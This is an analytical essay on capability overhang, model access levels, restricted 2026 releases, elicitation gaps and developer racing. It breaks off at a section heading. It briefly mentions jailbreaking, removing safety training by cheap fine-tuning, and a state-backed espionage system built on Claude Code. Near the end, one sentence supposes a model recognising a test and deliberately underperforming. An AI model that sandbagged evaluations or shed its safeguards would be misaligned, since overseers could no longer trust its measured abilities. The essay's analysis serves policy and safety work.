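# Capability overhang, access levels and the race to the bottom among foundation model developers

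## Foundation models and the levels of access to them

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as text, code and images, and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses. The same model may answer questions in a chat window, write software and summarise legal contracts. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A computer gives the model an input, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, can have hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone who has the finished weights and the machines to run them can use and alter the model.

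In late 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, let anyone download the weights of many of their models.

Each of these companies decides who may use a model and how much access they get, which may affect two risks. One is capability overhang, the gap between what a model can do and what people know about it or use it for. The other is a race to the bottom, in which rival developers each lower their safety standards because the others do, and all end up worse off than if none had. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), concluded that wider access increases the risk from overhang, and that it also increases the risk of a race if one assumes that the winner takes the market.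 Neither conclusion is obvious, because more people examining a model may find what its maker missed, and a developer that keeps its model secret can still race.

### Hosted use, fine-tuning and tools

Most users have no direct access to a model's weights. They use the model on someone else's servers, through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own program send prompts and receive outputs. A developer that hosts its own model can log what users do, limit the number of requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that hosted access also has drawbacks for users, because the developer may swap the underlying model without notice and filters can distort a user's idea of how well the model performs. A user whose request is refused learns little about what the underlying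 model could have produced.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose. It takes far less data and computing than the original training. Methods such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, further reduce the computing needed. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, distinguish three forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the user supplies examples of the output wanted. With a custom loss function, the user also decides which errors count and how heavily. With reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores the model's attempts. Developers fine-tune their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning. Brammer cites an experiment in which Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the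 safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. A bare language model only produces text. A developer or customer can connect it to a search engine or to a program that runs code, have it break a long job into steps, or divide a job among several copies. Safeguards are often part of this software too. Many developers use classifiers, which are programs that screen every request and block or redirect some. Two products that use the same weights can therefore behave quite differently.

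### The seven levels

Brammer sorts access into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. The scale builds on an earlier gradient of release by Irene Solaiman, first author on *Beyond Release*, and on work by Percy Liang's group at Stanford and by Toby Shevlane.

At Level 0 (fully closed), nobody outside the developer can access any part of the model, and sometimes only one team inside can. Brammer's examples are DeepMind's Gopher and Google's Imagen.

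At level 1, paper publication, the developer describes the model but does not release it. Outsiders learn that a capability is possible and, if the paper is detailed enough, much of how to reproduce it, including the training process, the settings and perhaps the code for cleaning the data. Brammer, citing Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, observes that such papers most help those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but would not have found it alone. A rival developer that has fallen somewhat behind is likely to be in this zone.

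At Level 2, query API access, outsiders can send prompts and receive outputs. They cannot see how the model arrived at an answer, but they can try to jailbreak the model by wording prompts to get past its safeguards. The developer can revoke access at any time. The public version of ChatGPT is at this level.

Level 3, modular API access, also goes by the name of research API access. The model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders additionally get information about its training or a view of some of its components. Bucknall and Trager give a much fuller picture of what such access could include. In their taxonomy a researcher might

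- see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next token, and change the rule by which it picks one;
- fine-tune the model;
- inspect the weights and the intermediate computations for a given prompt;
- modify those internals and watch what changes;
- get background material, such as the training data or sister models of different sizes.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers. They found that much current testing of what models can do requires only repeated sampling, preferably after fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, often need to inspect and modify those internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable systems.

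Brammer's Level 3 allows users to study a model under controls that prevent them from modifying it, including by fine-tuning. However, Solaiman and colleagues list fine-tuning as possible for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models that users cannot download. They add that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's guardrails even when the user doesn't intend it to. A hosted model that customers can fine-tune falls somewhere between Levels 3 and 4, and Brammer gives no rating for it.

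At Level 4, gated downloadable access, people apply or register, and those the developer approves can download the model to their own machines. They can then run it unobserved, fine-tune it and remove its safety features. Meta's OPT-175B is an example. Access stays restricted only if every approved user keeps the model private. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights were on the open internet a week after it began taking requests.

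At Level 5, non-gated downloadable access, anyone may download the files without applying, though the developer may still withhold some components. Brammer includes the weights among the components that might be withheld, but this wording is loose because the model can't run without them. At Level 6, fully open access, every component is free to download, so outsiders can in principle trace how the model was made and rebuild it. Brammer places BLOOM, a multilingual model from the volunteer coalition BigScience, at this level. The common term "open-weight model" covers any model whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the data and code come with them.

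The largest step on the scale is between Levels 3 and 4. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can switch the model off or add a filter, but it can't do either to copies on other people's machines.

### Where the ratings come from

Brammer compares the seven access levels on six risks in a matrix of 42 cells, each rated on a five-step scale from relatively low to relatively high. The risks are capability overhang, the race to the bottom, deliberate misuse, the failure of rules and safeguards to bind users, AI systems that act without human oversight, and the entrenchment of bias. IST spent about six months on the matrix. Its staff reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, and sent a survey to people at leading AI developers, think tanks, governments and universities. A working group of developers, researchers and practitioners met privately and revised the matrix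 through many rounds of debate.

These ratings are expert judgement, and nobody measured anything at both Level 2 and Level 5 to check them. Brammer publishes no survey totals, no rule for turning evidence into a rating, and no record of how far the members disagreed. She explains that much of the subject was too new to have a literature, and that the group used its collective view where there was none. For capability overhang, she relies on the little research available and the group's consensus. She states the winner-takes-all dynamic in racing as an assumption and does not argue for it.

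Where something was unknown, the group treated the risk as higher. That may be sensible for a cautious policymaker, but it means that a high rating can reflect either evidence of danger or a lack of evidence. The matrix also covers only risks. Brammer discusses the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny and competition, separately, and they do not offset any of the ratings, so the colours do not show whether opening a model is a good idea on balance.

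The ratings are still worth testing because they come from people who had thought about the matter, they are specific enough to be shown wrong, and Brammer gives a reason for most of them.

### Available and usable

An access level describes what a developer permits, which can differ from what a given person can do with the model. Solaiman and colleagues build their analysis on this difference. A component is available if the developer has released it, and accessible if people have the means to use it. They divide these means into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills and licences) and utility (for example, whether the model handles the user's language or accepts images and long documents).

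Running a large open-weight model can require far more upfront spending than using a closed one. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes of memory when compressed to 8 bits each. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running it in this form requires at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers and electricity. In its original 16-bit form and with full-length inputs, it needs twelve chips, which cost $300,000. The chips for DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, cost about $256,000. By contrast, anyone with a credit card could send prompts to the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

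Those prices are from early 2025, and the purchase prices overstate the obstacle, because users can rent chips by the hour or pay a third party that already hosts the model. Developers also make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a large one, and Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. The distinction still holds, because a hospital researcher without engineering help, or a criminal with few computer skills, may get more out of a closed model with a good chat window than out of an open-weight model without one.

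Competing developers are in a different position. They have thousands of chips and staff who know how to use them, so they can use a downloadable model the day it is released. Usability therefore matters less for racing than for overhang. How much outsiders discover about a model depends on how many of them can work with it and how varied their purposes are. The number of people legally permitted to download it is a poor guide to either.

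### The restricted releases of 2026

Brammer's scale assigns one level to one model. Several important releases of 2026 do not fit it.

In April Anthropic began sharing Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, but kept it from the public. About 150 organisations received access under Project Glasswing. Jacobs writes in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that they went on to report more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. The model was at something like Level 2 for those organisations and Level 0 for everyone else. Brammer considers gating only for downloads, so there is no separate level for a hosted model restricted to selected users.

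In June Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that screen for certain topics, such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. When the classifiers catch a Fable 5 user's request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the requests caught are harmless (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The classifiers also screen for distillation, which here means collecting answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

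iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes a further restriction of a stranger kind. If Anthropic's system detects that a user is trying to build a rival frontier model, it makes Fable 5 less useful to that user, with no switch to Opus and no notice. A competitor who probes Fable 5 thus cannot be sure of seeing its full ability.

The pair that followed on 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is the clearest case, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model and its tests, confirms that the two share identical weights. The differences lie in who may ask for what:

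- Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests to write exploits, to test systems by simulated attack or to search compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models, as Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.1 і Mythos 5.1* lists them.
- Vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1 with the biology safeguards relaxed. At launch Anthropic promised a similar programme for cybersecurity "in the near future". eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations had access for the time being.
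- Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1. These customers get the benefit of the less restricted configuration for one task, without direct access to it.
- Some external evaluators test versions without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

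The safeguards visibly lower measured performance. Finance.ua reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two have the same weights, so the gap presumably comes from tasks on which the classifiers intervened, though some of it may be due to chance between runs. Anyone who judged the model from its public version alone would have underestimated its capabilities.

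OpenAI set a similar limit on GPT-6 Astra in the same month. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that the company would restrict the full cyber functions to a small group of testers (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026).

Access to frontier models now varies by user and by capability, so describing a release requires a table of user groups and kinds of task rather than a single number on a scale from 0 to 6. Brammer partly anticipated this problem. She calls the scale reductive and says it ignores the timing of a release and any limits on distribution other than gating. Timing already mattered in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, to give researchers time to look for harms.

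The scale does reflect the fact that all the restricted releases depend on keeping the weights from users. Anthropic and OpenAI can give different people different versions because the model runs on servers that they or their cloud partners control. Once the weights are available for download, users can run the model without a classifier.

### Two ideas from game theory

Arguments about racing use the concept of a Nash equilibrium from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only its own. The outcome need not be good for any player, and a game can have more than one equilibrium.

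The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad one. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or to cut the testing short, with these payoffs (the first number in each cell is A's, the second B's):

| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 4 by cutting back on testing and 3 by testing thoroughly. If B cuts back, A gets 2 by cutting back and 1 by testing thoroughly. A therefore does better by cutting back whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut back and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested thoroughly. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and a promise to test thoroughly does not change it unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise.

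Whether caution can last in this game depends on how much a developer gains by getting ahead of a careful rival. If the reward for being the only one to cut falls from 4 to 2.5, thorough testing by both developers also becomes an equilibrium, because neither gains by abandoning it alone. Cutting by both remains an equilibrium, so they may still end up there if each distrusts the other.

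## What capability overhang means

Writers on AI use "capability overhang" in at least five senses, which overlap enough to cause confusion. A measure that shrinks one kind of overhang may leave another unchanged or even enlarge it.

- Brammer means capabilities that a model turns out to have although its developers did not foresee them.
- Safety researchers often mean the elicitation gap. Elicitation is the work of getting more performance out of a trained model through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing at the time of use. The elicitation gap is what the model could do with better elicitation, minus what tests have shown.
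- OpenAI, in its publications of January 2026, means the adoption gap: what a model is known to do, minus what people and firms use it for.
- Unreleased capability is the lead that a developer's internal models have over those the public can use.
- Hardware overhang, an older sense, is computing power waiting for better algorithms.

Hardware overhang is about the world's stock of chips, not any particular model, so testing today's models would not reveal it. Suppose the machines needed for a very capable AI already exist, but nobody knows how to program them well. Whoever finds the missing algorithm can immediately run it on a large scale, and AI advances abruptly. The idea comes up in debates about pausing AI development because, if developers stop training large models while chipmakers keep producing, the first training run after the pause can be far larger than the last one before it.

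A developer may know what its unreleased models can do. The company may have tested an internal model thoroughly, and its staff may use it all day, while the public has nothing comparable.

In Brammer's examples, users found new ways of prompting that made models perform better and, long after release, new ways for models to fail. In another example, from December 2022, Jonas Degrave got ChatGPT to imitate a computer's command line, so that it printed what a real machine would have returned. A way of failing is hardly an ability, but in each case outsiders learned something about a model that its maker had not planned for. Brammer adds that fine-tuning can bring out further surprises. She calls the implications of this risk "highly speculative", since nobody can assess the danger of an ability that nobody has found yet.

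### Three quantities

Three quantities make the first three senses precise. Take one model and one kind of task, such as finding security flaws in software, and let

- C be the performance that the best feasible elicitation would produce;
- K be the best performance that anyone has demonstrated;
- U be the performance that people draw on in ordinary use.

The elicitation gap, C − K, and the adoption gap, K − U, add up to C − U, the difference between what the model could do and what people do with it. When someone discovers a better prompt, K rises, so the elicitation gap shrinks and the adoption gap grows by the same amount. The adoption gap then narrows as people start using the prompt.

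Brammer's sense also requires specifying whose knowledge is meant. If D is what the developer knew or expected when it released the model, the unforeseen capability is C − D. If users later discover more than the developer did, K exceeds D. A user who finds a way around a model's safeguards and keeps quiet knows more than either the developer or the public. Every known example of an unforeseen capability is a gap that has since closed, at least partly, because nobody can list capabilities that remain undiscovered.

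A single model can have a large gap in one sense and almost none in another. The scores in this table are invented:

| | C | K | U | Elicitation gap | Adoption gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly tested office assistant | 80 | 78 | 20 | 2 | 58 |
| Hastily tested coding agent | 80 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 0 |

The maker of the office assistant knows its product well, but its customers barely use it. Training courses would help them, while more testing would find almost nothing. The coding agent's customers already use every capability anyone has demonstrated, but the agent could do much more, and its maker based the decision to release it on a score of 45. If the task is breaking into computers, the coding agent's maker has a safety problem, while the office assistant's maker has a mostly commercial one.

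The arithmetic has limits. U can exceed K when people use models for tasks that nobody has tested. C is meaningless unless the available time and resources are specified, because a hobbyist with a free weekend and an intelligence service with a thousand engineers will get different results from the same weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the absolute ceiling of a model's ability as an increasingly elusive target. It reports that developers are moving towards the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could elicit within a given time. On this approach, a model has a separate elicitation gap for each kind of user its developer worries about.

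Nobody observes C directly, and a test result gives only a lower bound on it. When researchers report an elicitation gain, they are reporting the difference between an earlier K and a later one, which doesn't show how far the later K is below C.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games made by ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning. A player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people new to the game.

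When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for the same model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. The standard harness is deliberately minimal and treats all companies' models alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a conversation that has grown too long, a step known as compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for each setting of the model's reasoning effort, from which the difference follows:

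| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The most quoted figures, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are each harness's best result and come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 36 percentage points at the max setting to more than 80 at low. Higher spending does not explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 per run against $26,000 to $50,000 with the standard harness. It also used 49% fewer tokens in total on the games that both harnesses solved.

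OpenAI had explained the cause five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, which puzzled the company because the same model could finish commercial video games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at that time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

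These results show that a test can miss a large part of what a set of weights can do, even when a competent and neutral organisation runs it. Someone who saw only Astra's standard score would have greatly underestimated its ability at this task.

They do not show that anyone was surprised. OpenAI designed both features, trained its models to work with them and used them in its products. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the features are documented and any developer can call them. There was little or no overhang in Brammer's sense in September, because OpenAI already knew about the capability. The gap was between a published test result and performance under ordinary product settings.

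The results also don't show how large the remaining elicitation gap is, because ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure what a model could do beyond a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize changed both features together, so the September figures don't show how much each contributed. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says that they lack the complexity of the real world, and it declines to call Astra an artificial general intelligence.

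The lower score is also valid, because deciding what is worth writing down is itself an ability, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should manage with the minimal interface. A common interface also makes comparisons between companies fairer. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts provider-specific settings as long as companies clearly report them and the cost. The Provider Adapter is still the better guide to what a customer or a criminal could do with Astra next week, since both would have access to the same features.

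The weights still made a large difference. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored at least 96.7%. The comparison is rough because Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly hidden, but the choice of games is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

### Measuring the gain from elicitation

A difference in test scores is the simplest measure of an elicitation gain, but points on one test don't convert into points on another. In 2023, Tom Davidson and co-authors proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. Suppose that models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute score 40, 50 and 60 on a test. If a new tool raises the first model's score from 40 to 50, its compute-equivalent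 gain is 10. If it raises the score only to 45, and scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the gain is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

This unit is useful because laws and company policies often use a threshold of training compute to decide which models need careful testing. A cheap technique with a gain of 10 could give a model just below the threshold the ability of one well above it. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson's work as showing that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That figure describes a favourable case, not the usual effect of a prompt or a tool.

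Researchers outside a company can seldom calculate this unit, because it requires several models of different sizes, tested in the same way. The result also depends on the task, and a technique worth a factor of 10 on one task can be worth nothing on another. Compaction, for example, would presumably not help a model that answers single short questions, because there is no long conversation to condense.

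Goemans and colleagues sort the gains by source, and the sources differ in how well a developer can anticipate them.

Inference gain comes from using more compute when a model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try many answers in parallel. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort by repeatedly combining its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Researchers have begun to find regular relationships between inference compute and performance, so Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for this kind of gain.

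Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts and software that coordinates several copies of a model. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out espionage. Most products built on a model add nothing of this kind, but a developer can't try every combination before release. Once somebody finds one that works, others can easily copy it.

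Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws or dangerous pathogens. Only a few actors hold such assets, and outsiders can barely estimate their present effect, let alone forecast their future effect.

The clearest recent claim of a gain from the system around a model concerns Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 at high reasoning effort. NVIDIA then connected it to AVO, an agent system with a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent gets stuck. NVIDIA had developed AVO for a different job, speeding up the code that runs on its chips. With AVO, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. A separate system, VISTA, also completed them with the same model, using about 14% more actions than AVO.

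NVIDIA rightly warns against treating the gap between 30% and 100% as the contribution of its software, because the tests also differed in effort settings, interface and games. ARC Prize used its semi-private set, while NVIDIA used the public one, which engineers can study while building their systems. A controlled measurement would change only the harness, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Still, two separate systems completed every public level with a model that had scored 30% on the official test, so it is reasonable to conclude that the official score was well below C.

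### What people use

OpenAI drew public attention to the adoption gap in January 2026, defining it in two slightly different ways. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published on 18 January, describes the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report published three days later, compares what AI tools can do with "how typical users are using them". The difference matters because a firm may use a model heavily and gain nothing from it.

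The report's main finding is that a power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much of what OpenAI calls "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards an answer. It compared the 95th-percentile user with the 50th among Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models. The ratio per message was almost 3, so part of the difference presumably comes from power users sending more messages. OpenAI's employees used, on average, 15 times as much as the typical Plus user. Among more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as much per person as the lagging ones.

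OpenAI acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy and does not capture the full capability of its tools. It thinks the figure understates the gap, because the comparison leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and capabilities available only through the API. It also warns that Plus subscribers in poor countries, where $20 a month is a lot of money, may be unusually keen users.

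A more basic problem is that the sevenfold ratio compares one user's U with another's, while the adoption gap is K − U. Consumption of almost anything is uneven, and the heaviest users of electricity or mobile data will also be far above the median. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe needs little reasoning and would not benefit from seven times as much. To show a gap, OpenAI would need to find tasks that the model could do well and that typical users have but do not give it.

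Reasoning tokens are also a doubtful measure of how much capability someone gets. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra with the Provider Adapter scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none and 98.6% at max, and better software improved Sol's score while cutting its output to a sixth. This evidence is limited because it comes from later models playing games. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* similarly objects that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning as if it were productivity.

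More use would primarily benefit OpenAI, as heise online also notes, but the report does not discuss this. Its second half presents OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for selling to and working with governments. Osborne (2026), who heads the programme, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries which fall behind may find the gap hard to reverse. Fidji Simo's *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* presented the company's plan to address the overhang through its own products. The figures may still be accurate, but they need independent support because OpenAI sells the product it says customers should use more.

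Some figures show shallow use more clearly than OpenAI's ratio does. According to OpenAI's report, 19% of monthly ChatGPT Enterprise users have never used data analysis and 14% have never used reasoning. An October 2026 opinion piece in The National cites the Stanford AI Index as finding that 88% of organisations surveyed used AI in at least one business function in 2025, while use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every function. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that put generative AI use at 5.7% of working hours in August 2025.

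They do not show how much firms are missing. The same article reports a randomised study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar projects when they were allowed to use AI tools. The tools dated from early 2025 and today's are much better, but the study illustrates how a model can do well on tests and still not help in a particular workplace. Where that happens, K as measured by the tests is too high for that work, and some of the apparent adoption gap is good judgement by people who tried the tool and stopped using it.

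### Is the elicitation gap large?

Researchers disagree about how much undiscovered ability current models have. Those who suspect there is a lot argue that companies in a race put most of their staff and computing into building the next model rather than studying the current one. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, most of what people now know it can do was still unknown. People have since kept finding better ways to prompt models, connect them to tools and train them further, and it would be odd if this had stopped just now. Being unable to name a hidden capability is weak evidence that none exists, because an observer three years ago could not have named today's discoveries either.

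If this is right, a safety policy that requires a developer to stop when tests show a certain level of danger is flawed, because the model may have reached that level months before the tests show it.

The main counterargument is that developers have already elicited much of what their models can do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for a reward, is now a large part of training and should draw out most of the easily reached ability on those tasks. For messier tasks that are hard to score, an evaluator can set a rough upper limit by assuming that the model would do as well on them as on the practised ones. Using far more computing power when running a model might reveal abilities 6 to 12 months early, but this would be too expensive for most purposes.

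Sceptics of a large gap add that many failures look like a lack of ability. Models struggled with difficult bugs and unfamiliar code, and no prompt seemed to fix this. By the sceptics' count, Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems on a standard programming test with a bare command line and 74% with a better harness, a modest gain. Goemans and colleagues discuss the related objection that the underlying model remains the main constraint, because nearly all the impressive demonstrations of clever software use models at or near the frontier. They reply that better elicitation still lets more people achieve a dangerous result, even if the highest achievable level stays the same.

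Part of the disagreement is about what counts as elicitation. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, did much better than their predecessors at long problems. If reinforcement learning drew out an ability already in the weights, there had been a very large elicitation gap that almost nobody knew about, but if it created the ability, there had been no gap. Goemans and colleagues note that using extra computation when running a model did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning made it worthwhile, which fits either account. A workable convention is to count further training as elicitation when it takes a small fraction of the computing and data used in the original training, since an outsider could obtain that much.

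Most of the sceptical arguments date from 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model, and the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 weaken one of them. They show that a change of harness can raise scores by far more than seven points, at least on long tasks in which the model must learn as it goes. But they do not refute the central reply. Sol and Astra did well once the test used the conditions they had trained under, which is what one would expect if training had already drawn out most of the ability. The results are evidence of a large gap between some public tests and what products do, but much weaker evidence about whether the products themselves fall far short of C.

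The size of the overhang probably also varies by subject. Companies have spent heavily on training models to program, because customers pay for it, so the gap there is likely to be small. They have worked much less on getting models to run a shop or operate a graphical interface, and agents doing such jobs still make errors that better software might prevent. Nobody has a commercial reason to make a model as useful as possible for building a biological weapon. The reassuring argument from reinforcement learning is therefore weakest in some of the areas where a hidden capability would do the most harm. The upper limit taken from practised tasks would also fail if a model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, or if today's elicitation methods gradually stopped working on more capable systems.

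An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take the best models of 6, 12 and 18 months ago and run them in today's best harnesses with a fixed compute budget, first with their weights unchanged and then with a small amount of further training. The newest model would attempt the same tasks in the same harnesses, and all the tasks would be new and unpublished so that neither the models nor the engineers could have prepared for them. If the old models come close to the newest one, a large elicitation gap existed when they were released, and a similar one probably exists now. If they gain only a little, most of the progress came from the new weights, and testers can put more trust in what they measure. Even a small gain would be only a lower bound on the gap, because next year's methods might do better. Outsiders can run the whole experiment on open-weight models, but for hosted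 models they depend on the developer, which controls further training and can withdraw old versions.

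## How capability overhang changes with access

If a model can do more than anyone has demonstrated, only people who can use the model are in a position to find out. Brammer concludes that the risk from overhang increases with access, but her ratings for the separate levels are less regular than this summary suggests:

| Level | Overhang risk | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 0, fully closed | low | The developer can find and manage unexpected capabilities itself |
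| 1, paper publication | low-medium | Outsiders will hardly detect a capability from a paper, but the developer has "no control over the way the contained information is used" |
| 2 and 3, API access | low | If the developer tracks use, a capability is unlikely to "go undetected", and the developer can revoke access |
| 4 and 5, downloadable | medium-high | Users can "tweak, fine-tune, and crowdsource" on their own machines, where the developer may be unable to find or fix the result |
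| 6, fully open | high | More users can alter the model, and the developer can't revoke access |

The rating rises when a developer publishes a paper, falls when it lets the public use the model, and rises steeply when it offers the model for download. The dip is odd because developers that sell API access often publish papers about the same models, and opening an API does not cancel any risk the paper created. Brammer seems to have rated each level as if the developer had done nothing else. This barely weakens her argument, which depends mainly on the jump between Levels 3 and 4.

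Brammer bases the ratings on how likely an unexpected capability is to surface, how likely it is to lead to other harms such as misuse, and how likely the developer is to deal with it in time. She does not consider the size of the elicitation gap, the gap between what a model can do and what people know it can do. A closed model could have a very large gap and still get a low rating, because few people could stumble on what it can do. Her working group believed that third parties make most discoveries, after a model is released or leaked, which implies that many of a closed model's capabilities stay hidden. The ratings make more sense as estimates of the danger that somebody finds a capability where the developer can't respond than as estimates of the gap.

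She argues that the risk is higher at the upper access levels because wider access means more people probe the model, deeper access lets them get more out of it, and the developer can see and reverse less of what they do.

### Do more people probe an open model?

Making a model downloadable does not necessarily increase its number of users. In her discussion of bias, Brammer acknowledges that far fewer people work with downloadable models than with models behind an API, because running a model locally takes resources. Yet she justifies the high rating for fully open models partly by the growing number of users who can interact with them. These two claims are consistent only if people who alter a model matter much more for discovery than people who only prompt it.

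Her own examples of overhang do not support that. Jonas Degrave got ChatGPT to imitate a command line just by typing into it, and anyone with a text box can try a new prompting technique. Both discoveries were possible at Level 2, where she rates the risk low.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how hard they are looking for new capabilities. Someone with a routine request will discover one only by accident. The variety of users probably matters more than their number, because a structural engineer may recognise an answer as remarkable where a software tester would overlook it. A popular hosted model has this variety, but a downloadable model may lack it if only a few hundred well-equipped teams can run it.

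### Does deeper access reveal more?

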